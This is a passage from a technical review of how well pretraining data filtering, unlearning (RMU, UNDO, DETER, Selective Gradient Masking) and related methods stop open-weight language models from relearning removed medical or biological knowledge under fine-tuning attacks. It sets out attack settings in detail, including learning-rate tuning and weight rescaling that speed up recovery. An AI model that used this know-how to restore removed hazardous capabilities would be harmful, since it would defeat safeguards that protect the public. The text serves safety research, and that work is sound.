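The comparison between methods doesn't have this problem, since all models of one size have the same pretraining budget. RMU's share falls more steeply than the filters' shares as models grow, so the advantage of filtering was largest at 1.8 billion parameters. If the trend continues, the factor of 13 would be larger for models the size of those that companies release.

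Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering might grow with model size only up to some point and then shrink. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. They call for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

The target is also harder to reach for larger models, because each model has to match an unfiltered model of its own size, and larger unfiltered models have a lower medical loss. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters may pass the loss of the unfiltered 61-million-parameter model early in the attack, or even before it, and still be far from matching the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model. The curves therefore show the effort needed to cancel a filter's effect at each size, not the effort needed to reach a fixed level of medical knowledge, which is closer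 to what an attacker cares about.

### Knowledge confined to removable weights

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because any passage that the classifier misses goes into training as usual. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to reduce this dependence, called Selective Gradient Masking. The developer trains the model on all the text but steers knowledge of the target subject into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights at the end.

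They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology, about 3.7% of the tokens, as the target. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for it. Training then handled articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. The model processed them normally, but the method set the gradients of all other weights to zero before each update.
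- A tenth of the other articles went through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to manage without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. The third group of articles inevitably contained some biology that the labels had missed. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, they found that even unlabelled Spanish text updated the reserved weights most strongly. Zeroing those weights should therefore also remove much of what the model learned from the mislabelled biology.

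For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment (the strict filter). They also applied RMU to the unfiltered model. The attack updated all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until the loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's. Each step used the pretraining batch size of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and half of those tokens, about 260,000, came from biology articles. Steps therefore convert to biology tokens as follows.

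| Model | Steps to parity | Biology tokens | All tokens | Share of pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 26 million | 0.5% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 170 million | 3.4% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 184 million | 3.6% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million | 184 million | 3.6% |

The attack took 350 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, but each step processed 16 times as many tokens. As a share of pretraining compute, the attack was about 65 times as large. The number of biology tokens is a more informative measure. The unfiltered model saw between 140 and 190 million biology tokens in pretraining, depending on whether one counts the size of the corpus or the full length of the run. Undoing the filters took half to two thirds of that amount, which is close to teaching the model the subject again, while undoing RMU took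 less than a tenth of it.

The small differences in the table mean little. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the counts for the weak and strict filters may differ by only one test interval. Shilov and colleagues describe one attack setting and mention no learning-rate sweep. A different learning rate could change the counts for some models more than others.

The ranking also depends on when the comparison ends. For the first 150 steps, the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking had a higher biology loss than the strictly filtered one, but by step 350 the two were level. Stopping after 100 steps would have made Selective Gradient Masking look more durable, although the two methods are equal under the parity rule.

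The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking had a slightly higher general loss than the filtered models, so it may have relearned slowly because it was a worse model. To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran a new attack using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from steps 8,000 and 8,500 of the 9,689 pretraining steps, where their general loss was the same. Selective Gradient Masking resisted the attack for about as long as the weak filter, and did better than the strict filter only for the first 100 steps or so. Its durability is therefore comparable to that of filtering, and the evidence doesn't show that it is better.

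The study attacked models of only one size, so it can't confirm the trend that Rathi and Radford found. In a related test on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, it found that less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the weights that remain after deletion when the model was larger. This should leave an attacker with less to build on, but nobody measured how long these models would take to relearn Spanish.

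The two studies also disagree about how document filtering compares with RMU. Filtering took 6.5 or 7 times as many tokens to undo as RMU on Wikipedia, but only 1.5 times as many in Rathi and Radford's largest models. Accounting for model size widens the disagreement, since their ratio would have been even smaller at 254 million parameters. The studies used different RMU settings and filters of different quality, and one tuned the learning rate of the attack. The choice of text may matter as much as any of these differences.

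### A filtered model as the defender's target

Parity studies use the unfiltered model as the attacker's target. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead set a target for the defender, using a filtered model that had never seen the subject. Unlearning counted as a full success if the unlearned model relearned the subject no faster than the filtered model learned it.

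The experiments used subjects that are easy to separate, so that the filtering would be perfect. A 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each, and its filtered reference model learned only English. A 300-million-parameter model learned all four arithmetic operations, and its reference model learned only addition and subtraction.

Their attack ran for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. Every five steps they tested all ten runs and kept the best result for the attacker. This closely follows the definition of effort as a minimum, because the best learning rate for a 40-step attack may not be the best for a 500-step one. But the steps were small. On the Korean task each one covered at most 16,384 tokens, so each 500-step run used at most about 8 million. Shilov and colleagues needed more than that to undo RMU, using 13 million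 biology tokens over 50 steps.

The first experiment tested whether a model that behaves like the filtered reference model also resists relearning as well. Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until almost no difference remained. Under attack, it relearned Korean much faster than the reference model. When they trained a randomly initialized network on the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Both networks were trained on the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights.

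This suggested a defence. The developer first unlearns the subject in the ordinary way, then trains a fresh network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The fresh network picks up the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. The trouble is that it costs about as much as training a model from scratch, so Lee and colleagues looked for something cheaper. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

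damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The setting α controls how much of the old model is kept, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the model doesn't change, and when α and β are both 1, the network starts again from random weights. The developer then repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the unlearned model. More damage removes more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair.

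To measure what the extra compute buys, they placed each model on a scale between unlearning alone and filtering:

robustness = (UNDO − unlearning alone) ÷ (filtering − unlearning alone)

Each term measures performance on the removed subject after the attack, so 0 means the repair work achieved nothing and 1 means the model resisted the attack as well as a filtered one. On the Korean task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtering using 60 to 80% of the compute of retraining, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

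With α at 0.6, the repair on the Korean task used about 700 million tokens, or about 35% of the pretraining corpus, while the attack it had to withstand used 8 million.

Lee and colleagues also compared methods after 40 and 500 steps of fine-tuning. Ordinary unlearning methods degraded quickly. RepNoise and a method based on sharpness-aware minimisation, both meant to resist fine-tuning, lost much of their effect in the 500-step attack, while UNDO stayed close to the filtered model. These results rank the methods at two points, but they don't show how much fine-tuning would restore Korean to the bilingual model's level. A model that resists relearning as well as the filtered model for 500 steps could still be less resistant in a longer attack.

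UNDO worked less well on a real model. In tests with Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model, and the WMDP questions, Lee and colleagues were limited to 300 million tokens for the repair, 0.015% of the original pretraining, so they had to keep the damage light. An α of 0.25 lowered the model's score on the general test MMLU from 55% to 49%, and an α of 0.6, the value used in the smaller experiments, left it at 25%, which is chance. At 0.25, UNDO resisted relearning better than the unlearning methods it started from, but it did only about as well as the other defences once the loss of general ability is taken into account. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which is plausible, but no one has yet shown that a full-length repair would fix it at this size.

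### What a matched loss can hide

Matching an unfiltered model gives an attacker little if that model is itself weak. Rathi and Radford's smaller unfiltered models were too weak for multiple-choice medical tests, so an attacker who brings a filtered model of that size to parity lowers its loss but gains very little usable capability. Shilov and colleagues report that their Wikipedia models were also too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, and they note that loss is a proxy that may not reflect how well a model performs real tasks.

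Rathi and Radford's largest models are strong enough to test on medical exam questions, which is a better check than loss. Before any attack, the unfiltered model did much better on these questions than the filtered models, which scored near chance on two of the three tests. But Rathi and Radford tracked the attack by loss alone, so it's unclear whether a filtered model that matches the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers would also match its exam scores.

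Fine-tuning on medical papers can bring a filtered model's loss closer to the unfiltered baseline's without teaching it medicine. Loss on these papers depends on medical knowledge, but also on how journal articles are written and how often medical words occur in them, and a model can learn the last two from a small amount of text. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.0 and a filtered model has 3.6. If a little fine-tuning on any papers of this kind would lower any model's loss by 0.4, the filtered model closes two thirds of the gap without learning any medicine. The baseline, which was trained only on web pages, doesn't get this reduction because its loss is measured before the attack.

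Giving the baseline the same fine-tuning would correct for this. In the example, its loss would fall to 2.6, and the filtered model would have to make up the full 0.6 by learning medicine. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical documents and tokens from their medical test text, which should reduce the effect of article format. This filtering doesn't remove the effect of word frequencies, because a model rarely trained to predict "patient" or "lesion" can lower its loss a good deal just by giving such words higher probability.

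The problem should be smaller on Wikipedia, because all of Shilov and colleagues' models had already trained on millions of articles in the same style as the attack text and so had less style to learn. This may partly explain why their filtered models took so long to reach parity, and why the gap between filtering and RMU was so much wider than in the PubMed study.

These easy gains appear early in the loss curve. Rathi and Radford's RMU model began the attack with a loss of 10.73, three times that of the token-removal model and close to the 11.5 expected from guessing evenly among the vocabulary's roughly 100,000 tokens. Most of that loss disappeared within a couple of steps. A model can't learn medicine from 80,000 tokens, so those steps must mostly have undone the scrambling that RMU adds. A developer who compared the two models by their loss at release would have chosen the RMU model,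 even though it was 13 times easier to restore.

Deleting the reserved weights can inflate the loss by making a model assign far too low a probability to biology words, which one small correction would repair. Before comparing losses, Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a single adjustment for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, using both biology and other text. When they attacked the models matched for general loss, the biology loss of the Selective Gradient Masking model at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, then followed the same path. They attributed the early drop to knowledge that the method had removed only superficially.

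An average also doesn't show which parts of a subject the model has relearned. Shilov and colleagues found that, before the attack, loss was raised on a wide range of individual biology tokens. Nobody has published the same breakdown for a model at parity. Medical text ranges from dentistry to virology, so a model could match the baseline's average by becoming better than it at common topics while remaining worse at rare ones. Someone who wants help with a rare topic would then need more training than the parity figure suggests, and someone with a common question could need much less.

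## DETER and the gap between 0.1 million and 300 million tokens

In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi use some of the text that a filter normally discards. They pretrain on the text that remains, but pause at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting the medical documents they removed. The resulting 1.03-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on medical papers, about 20 times as many as a model protected by filtering alone.

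In DETER, the model with filtering alone needed only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, or two to three steps, to recover the filtered capability. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens, and the models never caught up with the baseline. Both studies removed whole documents before pretraining, so something else must explain the difference.

### Training against the removed text

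Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and the filter removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. On labelled test pages, this caught 99% of the medical pages, although fewer than half of the pages it removed were medical.

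The most clearly medical of the removed pages, amounting to 5% of all tokens, became the material for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one suppression step:

ordinary step: reduce the average of −log p(next token) on the filtered text

suppression step: reduce the average of log p(next token) on the removed medical text

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The second line is gradient ascent, the unlearning method whose effects Hu and colleagues reversed with short relearning attacks. Each suppression step used five times the learning rate of ordinary training at that point, or three times for the largest model. The extra steps increase compute by about 2%. They also increase memory use by a third to a half, because the optimiser keeps separate running averages for the two kinds of step.

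The timing of the suppression seems to matter more than the loss. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished, filtered model with 521 million parameters, using the same medical documents and a term to preserve its other behaviour. That model needed only 1.06 times as many tokens to reach parity as a model that was only filtered, compared with 13.5 times as many when suppression was spread through pretraining.

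### The attack and its results

The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on PubMed papers, 40,960 tokens per step, and measured its loss on held-out papers after every step. They repeated the attack with three random seeds, which changed the order of the papers, but pretrained each model only once. For each model and seed, they searched for the learning rate that reached parity fastest. At the three smaller sizes this was 2 × 10⁻³ for filtering, RMU and DETER. At 1.03 billion parameters it was 10⁻³ for filtering, 2 × 10⁻³ for RMU, and 10⁻³ for DETER on two of the three seeds. The next rates up and down were slower or never reached parity, so none of the best rates was at the edge of the search range, whereas two of Rathi and Radford's were.

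| Millions of tokens to parity | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| RMU on the filtered model | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

RMU ranks above filtering here, but it ranked below filtering in the studies by Shilov and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford. The results don't conflict. Those studies applied RMU to an unfiltered model, so they compared unlearning with filtering. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, so their figure shows what RMU adds to a filter. At the largest size, it adds about 0.05 million tokens, or roughly one step.

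Steps this large make the ratios coarse. DETER took about 51 steps to reach parity at 1.03 billion parameters. The ratio would be 17 if the filtered model had needed exactly three steps and about 25 if it had needed two, so the reported 20.4 is best read as roughly 20.

The ratio also depends on the optimiser. These models used Muon for most of their weights, in both pretraining and the attack. In versions that used AdamW throughout, an attacker needed 2 times as many tokens against DETER as against filtering at 113 million parameters, and 3.4 times as many at 224 million. With Muon, the ratios were 3.1 and 4.1. The two larger sizes, where DETER's advantage is greatest, have no AdamW results.

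### What DETER costs and where its lead narrows

Suppression could have made the model harder to retrain by damaging it. The table shows the increase in loss over the unfiltered baseline before any attack, at 1.03 billion parameters. For the questions, the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer, so an increase of 0.16 means the model gives each of those tokens about 15% less probability on average.

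| | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| RMU on the filtered model | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

DETER reduces the model's performance very slightly on general text and modestly on general questions. Its main side effect is on biology, the nearest subject that the model was supposed to keep, but most of that loss comes from the filter, and RMU and token filtering harm biology more. General damage to the model therefore can't explain why DETER lasted so much longer than RMU.

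DETER's lead over token filtering is less secure. It needed nine times as many tokens to match the baseline on PubMed papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the loss on medical questions and continued the attack on the two largest models, to 8 million and 16 million tokens. By the end, token filtering had caught up with DETER on the questions at both sizes, though DETER was still ahead of plain filtering. Token filtering caught up earlier on the larger model, which suggests that DETER's lead may not hold at greater scale, but these longer runs used a single seed.

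The researchers acknowledge that the budgets are also tiny in absolute terms. Fine-tuning a 1.03-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs, that would take about half a minute on one H100.

### The same gap in three units

The next table compares the filtered model in *DETER*, which reached parity, with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which did not.

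| Unit | *DETER*, filtering only | *Deep Ignorance* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.10 million | over 305 million | over 3,000 |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.0005% | over 0.055% | over 110 |
| Fine-tuning FLOPs | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | over 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | over 20,000 |

All three ratios compare the same two attacks. The ratio of tokens is 3,000. The *Deep Ignorance* models had 27 times as much pretraining text, so the ratio relative to pretraining is about 110. They also had 6.7 times as many parameters, so each token took 6.7 times as much compute, and the ratio of total compute is about 20,000.

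The FLOP ratio hardly depends on the formula. The usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token omits part of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) adds 12 × layers × context length × width per token to account for it. Here, this term adds about 17% to the smaller model's total and 8% to the larger one's, lowering the ratio to just under 19,000.

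The ratios are lower bounds because the longer attack stopped before parity, and they hold for these two attacks only.

Batch size can't explain the gap, since a step covered 40,960 tokens in one study and at most 32,768 in the other. The ratio in steps is therefore about 4,000, close to the ratio in tokens.

### Parity on papers without the answers

Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the attacked model predicted medical papers as well as the baseline, while O'Brien and colleagues counted until it answered questions as well as the baseline. For the three smaller model sizes, *DETER* also reports each model's score on medical questions at the first step where it matched the baseline on papers. These are the results at 521 million parameters, again as increases over the unfiltered baseline.

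| | Medical question loss before the attack | At parity on PubMed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| RMU on the filtered model | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

When the filtered model reached parity on papers, it was slightly worse at medical questions than before, and gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the baseline gave it. The same happened at 113 million and 224 million parameters. If the researchers had used question loss as their threshold, they would have recorded no recovery at the point where the attack is complete under the parity rule.

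Fine-tuning at a high learning rate may have done some general damage to the filtered model, which would hide a little real learning. Over the same steps, the model's loss rose by 0.09 on general questions and by 0.24 on biology questions. Even if such damage caused all of the biology increase and raised the loss on medical questions by the same amount, the underlying improvement on medical questions would be only about 0.07, a twentieth of the gap.

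This is the best evidence that a filtered model may reach parity by picking up the style and vocabulary of journal articles. It also means that 0.10 million is a poor estimate of the number of tokens needed to restore medical knowledge. A comparison with *Deep Ignorance* should use the number of tokens needed to match the baseline on questions, which the *DETER* tables don't include.

In RMU's row, by contrast, question loss fell by 3.72 and ended close to the filtered model's. The attack removed nearly all the loss RMU had added but left the filter's effect in place.

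### How large the gap was at the start

A small starting gap makes parity easy to reach. Before the attack, the 1.03-billion-parameter filtered model's loss on PubMed papers was only 0.21 above the baseline's, compared with 1.27 on medical questions. One reason for the small PubMed gap may be that PubMed covers subjects such as epidemiology and psychiatry, which the study's definition of medicine leaves out. Another is that much of the loss on any paper comes from ordinary English.

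In *Deep Ignorance*, the strongly filtered model started 7.6 percentage points below the baseline on multiple-choice questions and 11.9 points below on completions. These accuracy gaps can't be compared directly with a gap measured in loss, but the completion gap was large for that test because it equaled the baseline's entire advantage over guessing.

When the methods differ, the starting gap predicts little about how many tokens an attacker needs to close it. RMU began 4.05 above the baseline on PubMed papers, about 19 times the filtered model's gap, but needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to close it. In another experiment, Glarou and Jaggi trained two 113-million-parameter models with AdamW, one with separate optimiser averages for the suppression steps and one with shared averages. Sharing the averages raised the starting gap from 0.75 to 13.83, but the model reached parity slightly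 sooner, at 1.79 times the tokens the filtered model needed instead of 1.93 times. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps.

Using loss as the threshold does not always produce a short attack. In Shilov and colleagues' parity test on Wikipedia, where the models had less style to learn, undoing even the weaker filter took about 85 million biology tokens, roughly 700 times as many as the filtered model of similar size in *DETER* needed.

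Some of that factor comes from how they ran the attack, since a single step used more than twice as many biology tokens as the whole attack on the filtered model here. But the two studies both measured loss and still differ by a factor of hundreds, so the choice between loss and questions can't be the only cause of the gap.

### Model size, training length and filter strength

In the *DETER* results, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models grew ninefold. This doesn't suggest that larger models are harder to retrain. The pretraining text also grew ninefold, because every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For scale to explain the 3,000-fold gap, the trend would have to reverse and become extremely steep between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

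If 0.10 million tokens were enough at any size, they would be about 0.00002% of the pretraining text in *Deep Ignorance*, and the two shares of pretraining would also differ by a factor of 3,000.

The effect of training length is less settled. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 tokens per parameter, four times as many as Glarou and Jaggi, and neither study varied this ratio at a fixed model size. Longer training may teach the unfiltered baseline more rare facts, which would raise the level an attacker has to reach. It may also give a filtered model more related knowledge to build on, which would help the attacker. I know of no measurement of which effect is larger.

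The two filters missed similar proportions of the relevant documents in each team's own tests, about 1% in *DETER* and 2% in *Deep Ignorance*, so missed documents don't obviously explain the quick recovery. These rates depend on what each team labelled as relevant, and they don't count passing mentions on pages about other subjects.

Token filtering removes medical words wherever they occur, so it gives a rough idea of how much such mentions matter. At 1.03 billion parameters, it roughly doubled the number of tokens to parity. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal lasted almost nine times as long as document filtering. Both factors are much smaller than the 3,000-fold gap. Even with DETER, which goes well beyond filtering, models reached parity with less than a hundredth of the tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood.

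### Learning rate and the match between attack and test

The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fiftieth of the best rate for the largest filtered model in *DETER*, but it ran for so many more steps that it could have moved the weights further. At a constant rate, each weight could move by at most roughly 0.2 in the 10,000-step attack, compared with about 0.0025 in the short *DETER* attack. (Muon works differently from AdamW, but Glarou and Jaggi scaled its updates to be about as large.) The longer attack still didn't restore the answers, even though its limit was 80 times as high.

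A better learning rate could still have shortened the attack on papers. In the learning-rate sweep on the same strongly filtered model, raising the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ reduced the model's resistance from more than 510 steps to 126. If the attack on papers responded similarly, the choice of rate might account for a several-fold difference, perhaps more. No one has published results for that attack at a second learning rate, so the effect on the 305 million figure is unknown.

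*DETER* also matched the attack text to the test more closely, using PubMed papers for both, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers and tested with questions. The papers they trained on were highly relevant, since the collection includes some that the benchmark's developers used to write the questions. But papers and questions differ in form, and a model can learn to predict a paper's sentences without learning to state its facts when asked.

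Rosati and colleagues tested the effect of this match on the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the models on some of the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, with three seeds, and tested them on those questions and on held-out ones.

| Score after 293 updates | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly filtered model | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Unfiltered model | 68.9% | 60.0% |

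The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of questions at release. After the attack, the same filtered model weights scored above that on the questions used in training and below it on held-out questions. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the held-out score varied by about four points between seeds. On held-out questions, the filtered model was still almost 15 points behind an unfiltered model that had been through the same attack, so training on questions didn't eliminate the filter's effect.

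The choice of test clearly contributes to the gap, because the same attacked weights can reach parity on one test and miss it on another. Model size has no visible effect on filtering up to 1.03 billion parameters, and better filtering accounts for a factor of about 2 to 9 where researchers have tested it. These results can't separate the effects of learning rate, training length and subject, because *Deep Ignorance* differs from *DETER* in all three. Research on biological threats may be harder to relearn than medicine, since it relies on rarer facts.

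An inexpensive experiment on the public *Deep Ignorance* models would distinguish between many of the remaining explanations. A researcher with access to the attack papers could hold some of them out, repeat the attack with the rest, and record the loss on the held-out papers after every step. If the filtered models matched the baseline's loss within the first few steps, most of the factor of 3,000 would come from whether recovery is measured on papers or on questions. If they took millions of tokens, the gap would have to come from differences in the models, the subject or the attack settings. The *Deep Ignorance* baseline was already trained on scientific papers in its last phase, so the filtered models would benefit less from learning the style of papers than those in *DETER*. I therefore expect them to need considerably more than three steps to match the baseline's loss.

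## Step counts for models that behave identically at release

*DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* have visible differences, such as their models, text and learning rates. A step count can also depend on how a released model's weights are scaled, which no test of its answers would reveal. Two models with differently scaled weights can give the same output for every input and still need very different numbers of steps to learn the same thing.

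*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati et al., October 2026) draws two conclusions from this. The first, a mathematical one, is that the amount of information left in a model can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. The second describes the resistance of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models as "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular weights that represent the function. The first conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

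### The same function with different weights

Take a model with two weights whose output is a × b × x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same outputs, because both products are 1. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the product to 1.1 and trains on the input x = 1 with the loss ½(ab − 1.1)². To first order, a gradient step at learning rate η gives

change in ab = η × (1.1 − ab) × (a² + b²)

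The last factor is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the second closes the gap about fifty times as fast. At a learning rate of 0.01, the second model closes the gap in one step, while the first needs about 210 steps to close 99% of it.

Tuning the learning rate for each model removes the difference in step count. At a rate of 0.49, the first model also reaches the target in one step, although the same rate would move the second model's product to 5.9. Each model's best rate is roughly 1 ÷ (a² + b²), and an attacker who finds it can train one model as quickly as the other. A researcher who tested both at 0.01 would conclude that the first was 210 times as durable.

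This fix can fail when only some parts of a network are rescaled. For example, a third weight, c, could handle a separate task and also have to move from 1 to 1.1. With a and b at (1, 1), a learning rate of about 0.6 works for all three weights, and five steps are enough. With a and b at (10, 0.1), any rate above about 0.02 makes their product diverge, and at lower rates c barely moves at each step. Even at the best single rate, training takes about 230 steps. The two models still behave identically at release, but the attacker needs different learning rates for different weights to make the step counts equal.

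Rosati and colleagues prove the general version for plain gradient descent. Multiplying one part of a network by α and dividing another part by α to compensate has the same effect as leaving the weights alone, dividing the first part's learning rate by α², and multiplying the second part's by α².

### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

To see whether this matters for a real safeguard, they made rescaled copies of the unfiltered and strongly filtered models released by O'Brien and colleagues. The rescaling needed no data or training and left the outputs unchanged up to rounding error. In further training, it made the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly.

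The researchers put all four models through a 293-step attack that trained them on WMDP biology questions, the same attack that gave the earlier scores for the two released models. The attack used plain gradient descent on every weight and made one pass through 1,173 questions, four at a time, with another 100 held out for testing. The three seeds varied only the order of the questions.

| Model | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Training questions, step 293 | Held-out questions, step 293 |
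|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rescaling | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up by rescaling | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model matched the released unfiltered one. The rescaled unfiltered model reached 60% more slowly than the released filtered model and had a lower held-out score. Rosati and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for how the weights are represented. Later in the paper, they limit this conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say their argument concerns guarantees, not whether filtering is useful.

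### Whether the filter's advantage is an artefact

I think the experiment shows that step counts on these models are fragile, but it doesn't show that the filter's advantage is an artefact, mainly because it never compares both models at their fastest. It used rescaling to speed up the filtered model, but tested the unfiltered model only as released or slowed down. An attacker can choose the representation, so by the paper's own reasoning each model should be judged by its fastest version. The slowed unfiltered model shows that a careless comparison can reverse the ranking, but no attacker would choose to start from it.

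The unfiltered model would probably have gained from rescaling too. In their earlier paper with the learning-rate sweep, Rosati and colleagues tried a moderate rescaling on several Llama models. With rescaling, the unprotected model reached 60% on the biology questions in 20 steps instead of 100. If the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model sped up similarly, the filtered model would again need more steps than the unfiltered one.

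Even without that correction, the filtered model didn't catch up on held-out questions. Rescaling closed 8.7 of the 14.7 points between the two released models (about 59%), whereas it closed the whole gap on the training questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the training questions more closely, which would do little for an attacker with new questions. The data are too noisy to establish whether the remaining six-point gap is real. With only 100 held-out questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, though some of that error cancels when the models are compared because they all answered the same questions. Results also varied by several points between seeds.

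All four models used one fixed learning rate. A higher rate might have sped up the released filtered model as much as rescaling did. If so, the result would be another example of a badly tuned attack. The earlier paper suggests this is possible. Its rescaling tests used AdamW, apparently at the lowest learning rate in the sweep, since the starting figures match. The results of those tests are shown below, beside those for a learning rate ten times as high without rescaling.

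| Average steps to 60% or collapse | Low rate | Low rate, rescaled | Ten times the rate, no rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| RMU | over 510 | 23 | 30 |
| TAR | over 510 | 70 | 66 |
| GradDiff | over 510 | 196 | 70 |

For these models, rescaling achieved little that a better learning rate wouldn't have, and at least one of the rescaled TAR runs also damaged the model. The *Deep Ignorance* models may be different, but nobody has published the comparison.

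Rescaling also has a larger effect under plain gradient descent than under the adaptive optimisers that most attackers use. AdamW's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so in the two-weight model a step changes the product by about η × (a + b), which is 2η for (1, 1) and 10.1η for (10, 0.1). The difference is about fivefold, compared with fiftyfold under plain gradient descent. The Llama results confirm that rescaling can still speed up AdamW at a fixed learning rate.

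Noisy gradients may also explain part of the filtered model's slowness. At one learning rate, the ordinary AdamW attack failed to bring the strongly filtered model to 60% within 510 steps. At the same rate and without rescaling, Rosati and colleagues reached 60% in about 200 steps by averaging the gradient over many more examples before each update. Each of those steps used far more data, so the attack didn't necessarily take less compute.

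### What 293 steps can say about 10,000

The delay in the short test was also very small. The released filtered model took a median of 150 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the unfiltered model took 125. The researchers measured accuracy every 25 steps, so the difference is one measuring interval. The scores were also unstable, since the released filtered model crossed 60% and then finished the run at 58.5% on average.

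This makes it a poor substitute for the original 10,000-step attack, which trained on papers instead of questions. If a question averages 100 tokens, the whole run covered about 0.12 million tokens, or 0.04% of the original's 305 million.

Representation can explain the 10,000-step result only if the scaling of the filtered model's weights makes it start out much slower than the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues report no evidence that filtering changed the scaling. They show that rescaling can produce a delay as large as the filter's in a short run, but not that it caused the filter's delay. They could test their explanation more directly by repeating the long attack on papers from a rescaled starting point, with the learning rate retuned for each model.

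*DETER* already makes part of this correction by retuning the attack for each model. A uniform difference in the scale of the weights therefore can't account for DETER's twentyfold advantage over filtering. Differences in scale between parts of the network still could, since one learning rate doesn't correct for them. Glarou and Jaggi don't claim to know why recovery slows, but they suggest checking whether the models differ in how much medical knowledge remains or in how they organise it.

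I know of no published reply to the October paper, from O'Brien and colleagues or anyone else.

### Why removing information can't guarantee slow recovery

The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the *Deep Ignorance* test. It uses mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another and is zero when the two are independent. Rosati and colleagues apply it to two pairs of quantities. The first pair is the removed documents and the finished weights. Perfect filtering keeps the removed documents from influencing training, so their mutual information with the weights is zero, provided they were drawn independently of the documents that remain. The second pair is the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. If their mutual information is zero, nobody can predict the answers from the representation more accurately than by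 guessing from how common each answer is.

Suppose a developer wants to turn either measurement into a guaranteed minimum number of attack steps. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the measurement, so the guarantee has to cover every rescaled version of the model:

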